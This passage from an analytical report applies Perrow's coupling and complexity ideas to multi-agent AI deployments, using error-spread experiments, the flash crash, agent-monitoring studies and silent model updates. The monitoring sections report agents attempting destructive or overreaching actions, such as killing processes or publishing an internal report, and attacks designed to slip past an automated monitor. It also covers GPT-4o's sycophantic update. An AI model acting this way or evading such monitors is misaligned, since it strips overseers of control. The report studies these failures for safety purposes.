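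They define error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor is an estimate, from the text in the logs, of how much extra work arises from coordination failures between agents. The third column below is calculated from their average success rates:

| Architecture | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
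|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The task-level factors calculated this way run from 0.98 to 1.18, a little below the reported range. The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, the centralised team failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent, and on a planning task in Minecraft, the independent team failed 1.9 times as often.

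A factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The single agent failed in 53.4 per cent of cases, so even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a more general limit. If each of *n* agents makes an error with probability *p* and any error spoils the result, the team fails with probability at most *np*, so the ratio is at most *n*. In Banu's example, three agents each err 10 per cent of the time and the team fails 27.1 per cent of the time, a factor of 2.71. If a reviewer catches half of each agent's errors, the factor falls to 1.43. Yet Banu also describes the 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates, which confuses the two definitions.

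The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret because it is highest for independent agents, which exchange no messages and for which Kim and colleagues record a coordination failure rate of zero. Teams of independent agents used only 58 per cent more computation than a single agent.

The factor did not forecast performance well either. Decentralised teams had the highest success rate despite having the second-highest factor. When Kim and colleagues predicted success from the factor and their other measures, the factor had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. The figure of 17.2 does not measure the extra risk of using independent agents.

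### A coupling effect that came from the simulator

*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which an apparent effect came from the measuring equipment. Liu's measure sorts each agent's outputs into categories and calculates how far they are from being evenly spread. It then divides the average for the group by the average for agents that cannot communicate. A ratio above one is supposed to mean that the agents amplify each other's tendencies.

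In a simulation, agents working with images averaged 1.40 on a score meant to reflect how much agents influence each other, and agents working with text averaged 0.84. Nearly all of this difference came from the one module of the simulator that treated images differently from text, which added random noise and a shift to each agent's outputs. When Liu switched the module off and reran the simulation with everything else the same, including the random numbers, the image score fell to 0.87 and the text score did not change. With the module on, even isolated agents, which could not influence anyone, scored about 1.5.

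Liu then tested a real model, GPT-4o-mini, and found a ratio of 1.72 with images and 1.02 with text. Liu treats this as confirmation that the effect with images is real. But the tests on real models that Liu lists do not include isolated agents looking at the same images, so the images could have raised the ratio by leading every agent to favour certain answers, without any influence between them. The agents were also linked artificially, by a formula that moved each agent's distribution of answers 30 per cent of the way towards the group's average at every third step.

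Any measure of spread should show no spread when the agents can't communicate. Xie and colleagues' random codeword almost certainly passes this test, because an isolated agent has practically no chance of producing it. A plausible false claim might fail, because several agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake separately, which would look like contagion.

### Complexity or coupling?

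None of these researchers set out to measure Perrow's two properties, and their measures correspond to the properties only in part.

| Measure | What it records | Closest idea in Perrow |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | How often an agent passes on what it reads | Tight coupling (no buffer between steps) |
| Recovery rate δ | How often an agent drops an error | Loose coupling (a chance to recover) |
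| Spectral radius | Whether errors can return and multiply | Interactive complexity (feedback loops) |
| Damage from an error in shared input, compared with one agent's | How much depends on a common source | Interactive complexity (common-mode connections) |
| Coordination failures | Misread messages, clashes over tasks and conflicting records | Interactive complexity |
| Task-level amplification | Whether a team fails more often than one agent | Neither |
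| Liu's ratio | How far outputs differ from those of isolated agents | Neither, without a matching control |

The two rates come closest to measuring coupling, but they measure time in rounds rather than minutes. A round might take two seconds or a day, and a clerk could step in only during the day-long round. Xie and colleagues did examine the timing of corrections. When they intervened at step 2, the error had affected an average of one round of work, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. The increase is partly because more work exists by then, but it shows how much a later correction has to undo.

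Kim and colleagues' count of coordination failures is the most direct evidence about interactive complexity, because these failures occur only when agents work together. The failure rate was 1.8 per cent for centralised teams, 3.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 12.4 per cent for hybrid teams, which combine both kinds of connection.

When REPA predicts a system's response well, the system is behaving as an engineer would expect from its parts, which is close to what Perrow meant by linear. The gap between REPA's prediction and the actual response could therefore be a better measure of interactive complexity than REPA's score. Yu and colleagues treat the gap as error in their model, and some of it surely is, because the scoring is noisy. To use it as a measure of complexity, a researcher would first have to run the same case twice with nothing changed and find out how large the gap is.

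Perrow's system accidents also involve several failures, whereas the spread experiments mostly insert one. Inserting two faults together would come closer to his idea. Suppose that in the refund system an outdated policy alone causes wrong refunds in 2 per cent of cases, a misread receipt alone in 3 per cent, and both together in 30 per cent. Without interaction, the tester would expect about 5 per cent, so the interaction accounts for the other 25 points. A method that adds up effects, as REPA does, would miss the interaction. One fault for each of seven components gives 21 pairs to test, which is manageable, though the tester still has to think of the faults.

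### From test questions to live systems

Most of these experiments ended with an answer that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. A live refund agent, by contrast, moves money, and its mistakes may stay in a customer's record and mislead another agent a month later. A live system may also stop errors that would pass in a question-answering test, for example when a bank rejects an account number that doesn't exist. Errors could therefore spread more or less in live use than in the tests. Xie and colleagues leave long-running work with tools to future research, and Yu and colleagues do the same for workflows that adapt and use tools.

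Results varied a lot between tests. Kim and colleagues found that the best team improved on a single agent by 81 per cent in financial analysis, while independent agents did 70 per cent worse than a single agent in the planning task. A formula they fitted to all the tasks picked the best architecture for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, but it was much weaker at predicting success rates, especially on types of task it had not been fitted to. REPA's rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subjects. Xie and colleagues' model's predictions were typically off by 3 to 7 percentage points with codewords and by about 17 points with realistic attacks.

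A better model does not necessarily solve the problem. The largest model Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every configuration before they inserted errors, but teams of agents using it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

Fault injection also does not measure how often errors arise. If one refund request in 200 contains a false claim that the agents might believe, and 30 per cent of those claims lead to a payment, the company will make about 15 wrong payments for every 10,000 requests. Injection measures only the 30 per cent, so the company has to get the one in 200 from its records, and that rate will rise if fraudsters learn which wording works.

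The method transfers to live systems better than the published numbers do. A company can copy its refund system, disconnect the copy from the bank, and plant errors taken from its own past incidents. It can also plant a different random codeword in each component's output. If the intake agent's codeword turns up in an agent that the dependency graph shows no path to, the graph is missing a connection.

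## Does the speed at which agents act measure tight coupling?

The spread experiments count time in rounds, but a bank transfer takes seconds and a clerk takes minutes. An agent's speed in actions per minute is a poor measure of tight coupling, even though it is easy to read from a log. Perrow's definition concerns the time and slack left for recovery, so a fast process can be loosely coupled if people can still correct its mistakes, and a slow one can be tightly coupled if they can't.

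### Time available and time needed

Engineers who design safety systems for industrial plants already compare the time needed to respond with the time available, which they call the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition published by an association of equipment users, describes it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. The safety system has to respond within that period even in the worst case. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a slightly different wording from the same international standard, IEC 61508, in which the period ends when the corrective action has to be complete. The difference matters when the action itself takes time, because a valve that needs 20 seconds to close must start closing at least 20 seconds before the deadline.

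For an AI deployment, the same comparison can be written as a ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{time before the harmful effect becomes irreversible}}{\text{time needed to notice, understand and stop it}}$$

This report calls *S* the slack ratio, though this is not a standard term. If *S* is below 1, the response comes too late. The numerator resembles the time-delay indicator that Williams and Yampolskiy estimated to the nearest order of magnitude.

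Suppose a payment agent sends money to a fraudster's account, and a reviewer needs five minutes to notice, understand and stop the payment. The agent works at the same speed in all three cases below:

| Case | Time before the payment is final | Time needed to respond | Slack ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payment | 2 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.007 |
| Payment with a 24-hour hold | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 288 |
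| Same hold, but the agent pays at 6 p.m. on Friday and the office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday | 24 hours | 63 hours 5 minutes | 0.38 |

Actions per minute would give all three cases the same score. In the third case, a company that timed its reviewers only on weekday mornings would report 288 and still lose the money, which shows why the engineers insist on using the worst case.

The result also depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the intake agent misreads an account number on Monday and the payment agent uses it on Thursday. Counted from the misreading, the company had three days to catch the error, but nobody could have used that time if the wrong number sat unseen in the shared memory. Refinery engineers deal with this, as PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) explains, by dividing process safety time into the time a fault takes to reach the level that triggers the safety system and the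 time that remains for the system to act. A company could likewise start both clocks at the earliest sign that a person or a monitor could have noticed. If nothing would have shown the mistake until the money was gone, the slack ratio is zero.

Speed matters when many actions compete for one reviewer. Suppose an agent sends 60 payments an hour, each of which becomes final after 24 hours, and a reviewer working without a break spends five minutes on each. After six hours the agent has sent 360 payments, which take 30 hours to review. The reviewer reaches the last of these just as it becomes final and misses the deadline for every later payment. At 12 payments an hour there would be no queue. The calculation of response time should therefore include the agent's action rate and the number of reviewers.

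### What a clock leaves out

The slack ratio does not cover Perrow's other marks of tight coupling. Reversibility is not on his list by name, but it belongs with them because it decides when the numerator's clock stops. A company could observe each of these in a drill:

| Mark of tight coupling | What to observe | Example in a payments department |
|---|---|---|
| Actions cannot be undone | The share of actions, and of money, that staff manage to reverse, and how long it takes | Try to recall ten test payments an hour after sending them |
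| Parts have no substitutes | The time needed to restore the service after removing one part | Switch off the checking agent and have clerks do its work |
| Work cannot wait | The longest pause before someone misses a deadline or records go wrong | Stop every agent in the middle of a batch |
| Steps have a fixed order | The share of steps that still work when staff move them | Approve the payment before checking the invoice, and see what breaks |

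These results should stay separate from the slack ratio, because the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, a department might have a whole day to recall any payment but no clerk who still knows how to check an invoice by hand.

Reversibility is the only one of the four with large-scale data on agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible.

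The 0.8 per cent figure is reassuring about single actions but much less so about whole runs. If each call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action 55 per cent of the time. Such actions probably cluster in certain deployments, but Anthropic could not check this because it could not reconstruct runs from the sample. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A bank's agents would probably have a higher share of irreversible calls. The count also gives equal weight to a thank-you email and a leaked customer list, so a payments department would do better to count the money it could not get back.

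### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, automated systems had already acted too fast for the people supervising them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) quotes the official report by the two US market regulators. The report begins with a group of mutual funds that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Their program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Under such a rule, the program sells faster when others trade more, and trading volume during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

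| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:42 | The Dow Jones index of leading shares is down about 3.9 per cent on the day |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders waiting in the futures market have fallen below 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.16 per cent |
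| 3:08 | The futures price is nearly back where it started |

The Dow figures come from the SEC, which regulates the US stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These programs raced to take the last contracts at each price before slower traders could, which pushed the price further. Their speed therefore mattered relative to other traders as well as to regulators.

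The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening in the market, so it cannot have worked by giving people time to understand. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses because they stop traders racing each other and make them submit their offers together when the market reopens. If a system can be stopped and safely restarted before anyone understands the problem, the denominator of the slack ratio no longer includes the time needed to understand it, which is the longest term.

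Part of the evidence that the pause stopped the fall comes from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. It testified that futures and the equivalent stock product had moved almost together until the pause, when futures stopped falling and the stock market, which had no such mechanism, continued its steep decline. CME had an interest in crediting its own software, and buyers might have returned anyway. Still, both markets were following the same index, and their prices diverged when trading stopped in only one of them. A committee that advised regulators after the crash agreed that the pause had worked, but according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

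Stock exchanges had a rule for halting the whole market, known as a circuit breaker, but it could not have helped. It required the Dow to fall 10 per cent, and it allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the selling began (*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021, prepared for the SEC by exchanges and trading firms). A drill on a quiet morning would not have exposed this problem, because the circuit breaker itself was in working order.

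### What later trading halts achieved

After the crash, regulators lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent of the S&P 500, moved the cut-off to 3:25 p.m. and shortened the halt to 15 minutes. They also added limits for single shares. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price leaves a set band and does not return within 15 seconds.

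The market-wide rule came into use four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The S&P 500 fell further after every halt. The MWCB Working Group argues that the halts were not meant to stop the decline, and that they calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that second-to-second price swings quickly became smaller after trading resumed. But every fall of 7 per cent under the new rules led to a halt, so there is no similar day without one to compare. A study by a stock exchange trade group, reported by Investment Executive, also found that returns stabilised, but that the gap between buying and selling prices widened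 after the halts, which makes trading more expensive.

Stopping one part of a system can also harm the parts that rely on it. On 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the opening of nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of shares that trade as one product. The funds themselves kept trading, and InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 19 per cent of them fell by 20 per cent or more. Traders probably found it hard to value a fund when half of its shares had no current price. The safeguards had loosened the coupling in time, but the funds still depended on the shares' prices. A payments department would have the same problem if it paused the checking agent and left the payment agent running.

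March 2020 also gives an unusual measurement of how quickly people can stop an automated system. The stock exchanges halted trading automatically, but the futures exchange relied on staff who were waiting for the announcement on an open conference call, with only one thing to do. They still took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. A response that fast would give a slack ratio of only about 0.03 for a payment that becomes final in two seconds. The records also provide evidence on reversibility, since options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts, while the futures exchange cancelled none.

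### How closely people watch agents

The best data on how long agents run between human interventions come from Anthropic's February study of its programming agent, Claude Code. The study timed each turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question or a user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

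Turn length is a measure of how much an agent can do before it next reports to someone. It is not the response time, because a user who is watching can interrupt at any moment. Experienced users seem to supervise in this way:

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

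Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Users also interrupt for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not report how long a fault had been under way when the user stopped it, which is needed to calculate the slack ratio. A company could calculate this from its own logs by subtracting the time of the first wrong action from the time of the interruption.

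The sample of tool calls suggests that people supervise agents least when events are hardest to follow. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

A user's approval may be a weak check on an agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show how many people approved without reading. But when the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission checks. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar process in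 other organisations as "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly departs from written procedure. An analyst who read only the procedure would count an approval step that many users had switched off.

To find out how often people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

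These testers had as much time as they wanted, because the command could not run until they answered. The slack ratio was as high as anyone could ask for, and 86 per cent still let the command through. People may be more careful with their own files than with a test project, but the result shows that a high ratio makes a response possible without making it likely. A more useful figure would be

$$P(\text{response time} < \text{time before the effect is irreversible}),$$

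the probability that someone acts in time, with "never noticed" counted as an infinite response time. For these testers it was 0.136. A company can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many its staff stop.

### Can AI monitors keep the ratio steady?

If agents act faster, the AI systems monitoring them can also respond faster. Suppose improvements shorten the time before a mistake becomes irreversible from 20 seconds to two, and shorten an automated monitor's response time from five seconds to half a second. The time available is still four times the monitor's response time.

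There is good evidence for part of this argument. In the same experiment, Anthropic gave the dangerous commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action before it runs. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. Inside the company, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across some 2,000 groups of programs and delete training jobs that used hundreds of processors. A person would have needed far longer to understand this mistake than to make it. Agents are also getting better at monitoring long processes. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79 per cent of their tasks in monitoring training runs, compared with 46 per cent across all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

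Yet the ratio holds steady only for faults that the monitor recognises. For the rest, a person has to notice, and people do not get faster:

| Kind of fault | Ratio before | Ratio after agents speed up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises it | 20 s ÷ 5 s = 4 | 2 s ÷ 0.5 s = 4 |
| Only a person would recognise it | 20 s ÷ 300 s = 0.07 | 2 s ÷ 300 s = 0.007 |

An average across both kinds would hide the tenfold fall. Perrow's system accidents are more likely to be the kind the monitor misses, because they involve interactions that nobody anticipated. An AI monitor can catch these better than a fixed rule can, because it can judge an action that no one has listed. In one case, auto mode blocked an agent that responded to a failed upload by trying to publish an internal report on a public website.

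People are also a weak backup for the monitor. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, so putting a person behind the monitor would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Auto mode at first missed 12 per cent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

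A monitor that can stop an agent is another fast component and adds its own arrows to the dependency graph. Like such a monitor, the programs that made the flash crash worse were reacting to other programs. A company that adds monitors should test them with planted faults too, including false alarms, and record what the rest of the system does while an agent is stopped.

The handover to people needs its own test. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user, who may not have watched the agent for hours, then has to judge it after several blocked actions. A drill could start at that point, while the user is busy with something else, and time how long the user takes to find out what the agent was doing.

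## Can the spread of model updates be measured as coupling?

Most companies access their models over the internet from a provider, so the underlying model can change overnight even if a company has measured how long its own agents and reviewers take. If a provider can change every customer's product at once, and customers can neither delay nor undo the change, provider and product are tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

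### How a change reaches a product

Software requests a model from a provider by name. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while a name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 should always fetch the same version. Using the second kind of name is called pinning. A product that uses an alias changes when the provider points the alias to a different version, even if the product's developers haven't touched the code. OpenAI re-pointed its chat-latest alias on 7 October 2026, while recommending other models for customers' products. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count ten releases behind the name deepseek-chat in 19 months.

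However, a pin works only until the provider shuts the model down, after which every request to it fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) lists the notice that providers promise before a shutdown: at least six months for OpenAI's generally available models, at least 60 days for Anthropic's, and as little as two weeks for previews. Sometimes another host still offers the model. Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service.

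A pin also covers only the model. Providers add a system prompt (standing instructions read before each request), safety filters and software that routes requests to different models or machines, and they can change any of these without changing the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a list of what their aliases currently pointed to.

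### Three measures

The first measure is the share of users exposed before anyone detects a fault. Suppose a provider rolls out an update evenly over *T* hours, detects a fault after *d* hours and stops. If *g* is the share of users whose products hold the update back, the exposed share is

$$E = (1-g)\,\min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right).$$

With detection after six hours, the results are:

| Rollout | No product holds the update back | Products with 40% of users hold it back |
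|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 24 hours | 25% | 15% |
| Instant | 100% | 60% |

The second measure is rollback time, which runs from the decision to undo the update until the last affected user has a working version again. Detection time plus rollback time is the denominator of the slack ratio for a whole customer base. The third measure is the share of dependent products that pin a version or test a change before accepting it. Pinning and testing need to be counted separately, because a product that uses an alias can test a change only after its users have it, and a product that pins a version but later switches without testing has only postponed the risk.

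A slower rollout can delay detection, though the example assumes it does not. If a fault affects one request in 200, a provider needs about 600 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At 10,000 requests a day, that takes under an hour and a half if every request goes to the new version, but six days if only 1 per cent do.

### Two faulty updates

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent small files describing new kinds of attack. One of these files caused a worldwide outage in 2024. Like an AI model update, it spread from one supplier to many dependent systems. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the times, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates the reach. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company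 withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* gives the number of ChatGPT users.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Windows computers crashed | The model flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions |
| Release | 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, without stages | From Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April |
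| First countermeasure | 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes | Late on Sunday 27 April, after about three days |
| Recovery | About 99% of installations online again by 29 July | Full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours |
| Reach | 8.5 million devices | Up to 500 million active users |

The crashes were easy to notice. CrowdStrike doesn't say when it detected them, but it must have done so before it withdrew the file, 78 minutes after release. Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and recovery took about ten days. If a company reported only the time it took to withdraw an update, this one would look quick to undo.

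The share of machines reached also depends on which machines are counted. Microsoft notes that 8.5 million devices were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the exposed share should count only machines that ran CrowdStrike's software. Every one of those that was online with a recent version could receive the file. If CrowdStrike had released it evenly over 24 hours and still withdrawn it after 78 minutes, about 460,000 machines would have received it, roughly 5 per cent as many.

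Testing had missed the fault because several checks had the same gap. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file required the software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. The tests and four earlier updates of the same type had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read a value there.

Customers' version controls did not help either. Customers could choose to run a version of the software one or two releases old, but that setting did not apply to these small files, which arrived through a separate channel. A survey of version pinning would have counted these customers as protected. A product with a pinned model is likewise exposed when the provider changes a safety filter.

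The GPT-4o fault was a change in behaviour, and OpenAI was not sure of it until about two days after the rollout was complete. If detection takes three days, a rollout has to last 12 days to limit exposure to a quarter of users. Even a rollout that slow might not have helped. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training. The check and the probable cause shared a signal, which is a common-mode connection, so a slower rollout judged by the same ratings might only have produced more approval.

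Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial, which resembles Perrow's interactive complexity.

Software can hide a crash by catching the error and carrying on, which Kim found in about 8 per cent of genuine migrations away from retired models. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

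### Measuring a change of behaviour

To detect changes in behaviour, a company can save a set of past requests and run them on the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing the results:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr].$$

This is the probability that version *t* and version *t* + 1 choose different outcomes for a request *x* drawn from the set 𝒟. (Here *g* stands for a version's choice, not the share of users above.) For a refund agent, the outcomes might be to pay, refuse or ask a person. If 60 of 1,000 requests come out differently, *D* is 6 per cent. As *RADE* points out, the statistic does not detect a change in content when the outcome stays the same, so *D* would not rise if the agent still paid but now paid the wrong amount.

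The 6 per cent figure also needs a baseline, because models vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two samples from the same version. If two runs of the old refund agent differ on 50 of the 1,000 requests, most of the 6 per cent is noise.

Average scores can hide changes in both directions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. Depending on the benchmark and the pair of models, 12 to 24 per cent of questions changed. On an instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall, but did reliably worse on 8.3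 per cent of the questions. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels, their procedure found almost no changes, so noise does not explain the result. However, they chose benchmarks on which the models often got the same question right on some runs and wrong on others, so routine work such as refunds would probably change less.

Much of the damage may come from small differences in format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the same instruction test, but the gap almost disappeared when formatting errors were not penalized. A person might not notice such an error, but a payment program that requires an exact format could reject the answer.

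Kaplan's experiments suggest that whether a test detects drift also depends on the model's settings. He trained a small model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share grew. A company that tests an update with reasoning on but later turns it off to save money could therefore miss the drift. Because Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, his results don't show how often providers' updates cause it.

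### How many products pin or test?

The best figure on pinning comes from open-source software. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, found at least one unpinned model name in 72 of 200 projects, or 36 per cent. The figure is approximate because they used a program to detect the unpinned names. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, later tested an extended version of the program on hand-labelled files. It caught 84 of 98 cases of unpinned names and raised 13 false alarms. The 36 per cent also gives every project equal weight, regardless of how many users it has. A provider could measure pinning better from its own logs, because each request includes a model name.

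Such counts also need to follow current naming rules. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic's model names have had no date since Claude 4.6 but still refer to fixed versions. A program that identifies fixed versions by their dates would wrongly count these names as aliases.

Testing appears to be rarer than pinning. Kim studied changes that developers made to open-source software when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Only 4.5 per cent of their notes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although some teams may have tested without saying so. An estimated 82 per cent of the moves to a new model came after the shutdown date, but not all of these products had been broken. Two assistants who read a sample of the late changes classed 40 per cent as repairs and 45 per cent as planned changes with no breakage mentioned.

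Teams tended to act earlier when they had longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of its retirements, and between 79 and 98 per cent of changes came late, compared with 13 per cent for an OpenAI service that gave a year. Replacing that service required rewriting code, which may also have encouraged people to plan. Products that could already switch easily between models were about as late as the rest, so the existence of a substitute is a weak predictor of how quickly a team will use it.

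Pinning a version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model name that Anthropic documents as fixed. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs, but in a later set of runs it did so every time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o and found a strong effect in May 2026 but none in eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. Faults in serving a model can also change what users get. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of routing errors in 2025 that affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

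A company should therefore rerun its saved requests on a schedule, even when the version name has not changed. Chishti and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each kind of risk and blocking an update that fails any of them. For example, a company might block an update to a refund agent if the agent ever pays above its limit without approval, even if its average accuracy improves.

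### The cost of waiting

Holding updates back loosens the coupling but also delays fixes. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says that the faulty file targeted newly observed malicious activity, which is why speed mattered.

Suppose that one security update in 100 is faulty and harms every customer who receives it in the six hours before detection. Attackers meanwhile harm some of the customers who are still waiting for the fix. With an even rollout over 24 hours, the average wait is 12 hours. The table shows the average number of customers harmed per update, out of 10,000:

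| Rollout | Attackers hit 1 in 10,000 waiting customers an hour | Attackers hit 1 in 1,000 waiting customers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 100 | 100 |
| Evenly over 24 hours | 25 + 12 = 37 | 25 + 120 = 145 |

The slower rollout is safer when attacks are rare and more dangerous when they are common. A low exposed share is therefore not always better, so a provider should report it with the time an urgent fix takes to reach nearly all customers.

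Providers could keep a fast channel for urgent fixes and a slow one for everything else. CrowdStrike did this, and its faulty file went out through the fast channel, without the staged release that new versions of the software received. The company has since added staged releases to that channel, starting with a small group and pausing to monitor before each wider release, and has given customers more control over when and where updates arrive. Each channel needs its own figures for exposed share and rollback time, because an average across both would have hidden the difference between them.

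## Does concentration on a few shared models make failures spread?

A faulty release can reach every user of a model at once, but a shared model can also fail everywhere because of a flaw it has had from the start. If a supplier, its bank and the payments department it invoices all use a model that misreads a certain kind of forged invoice, each will make the same mistake when it receives one. These failures have a common cause and don't pass from one company to the next, as planted errors pass between agents.

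In Perrow's terms, the shared model is a common-mode connection, which he listed under interactive complexity, not tight coupling. Coupling depends on other facts, such as how quickly the companies using it could switch to another model. A common-mode connection has many outgoing arrows on a dependency graph (a high out-degree), but a graph of one company's deployment won't show that its bank uses the same model. Finding that out requires looking at the whole market.

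### The chance that two deployments share a model

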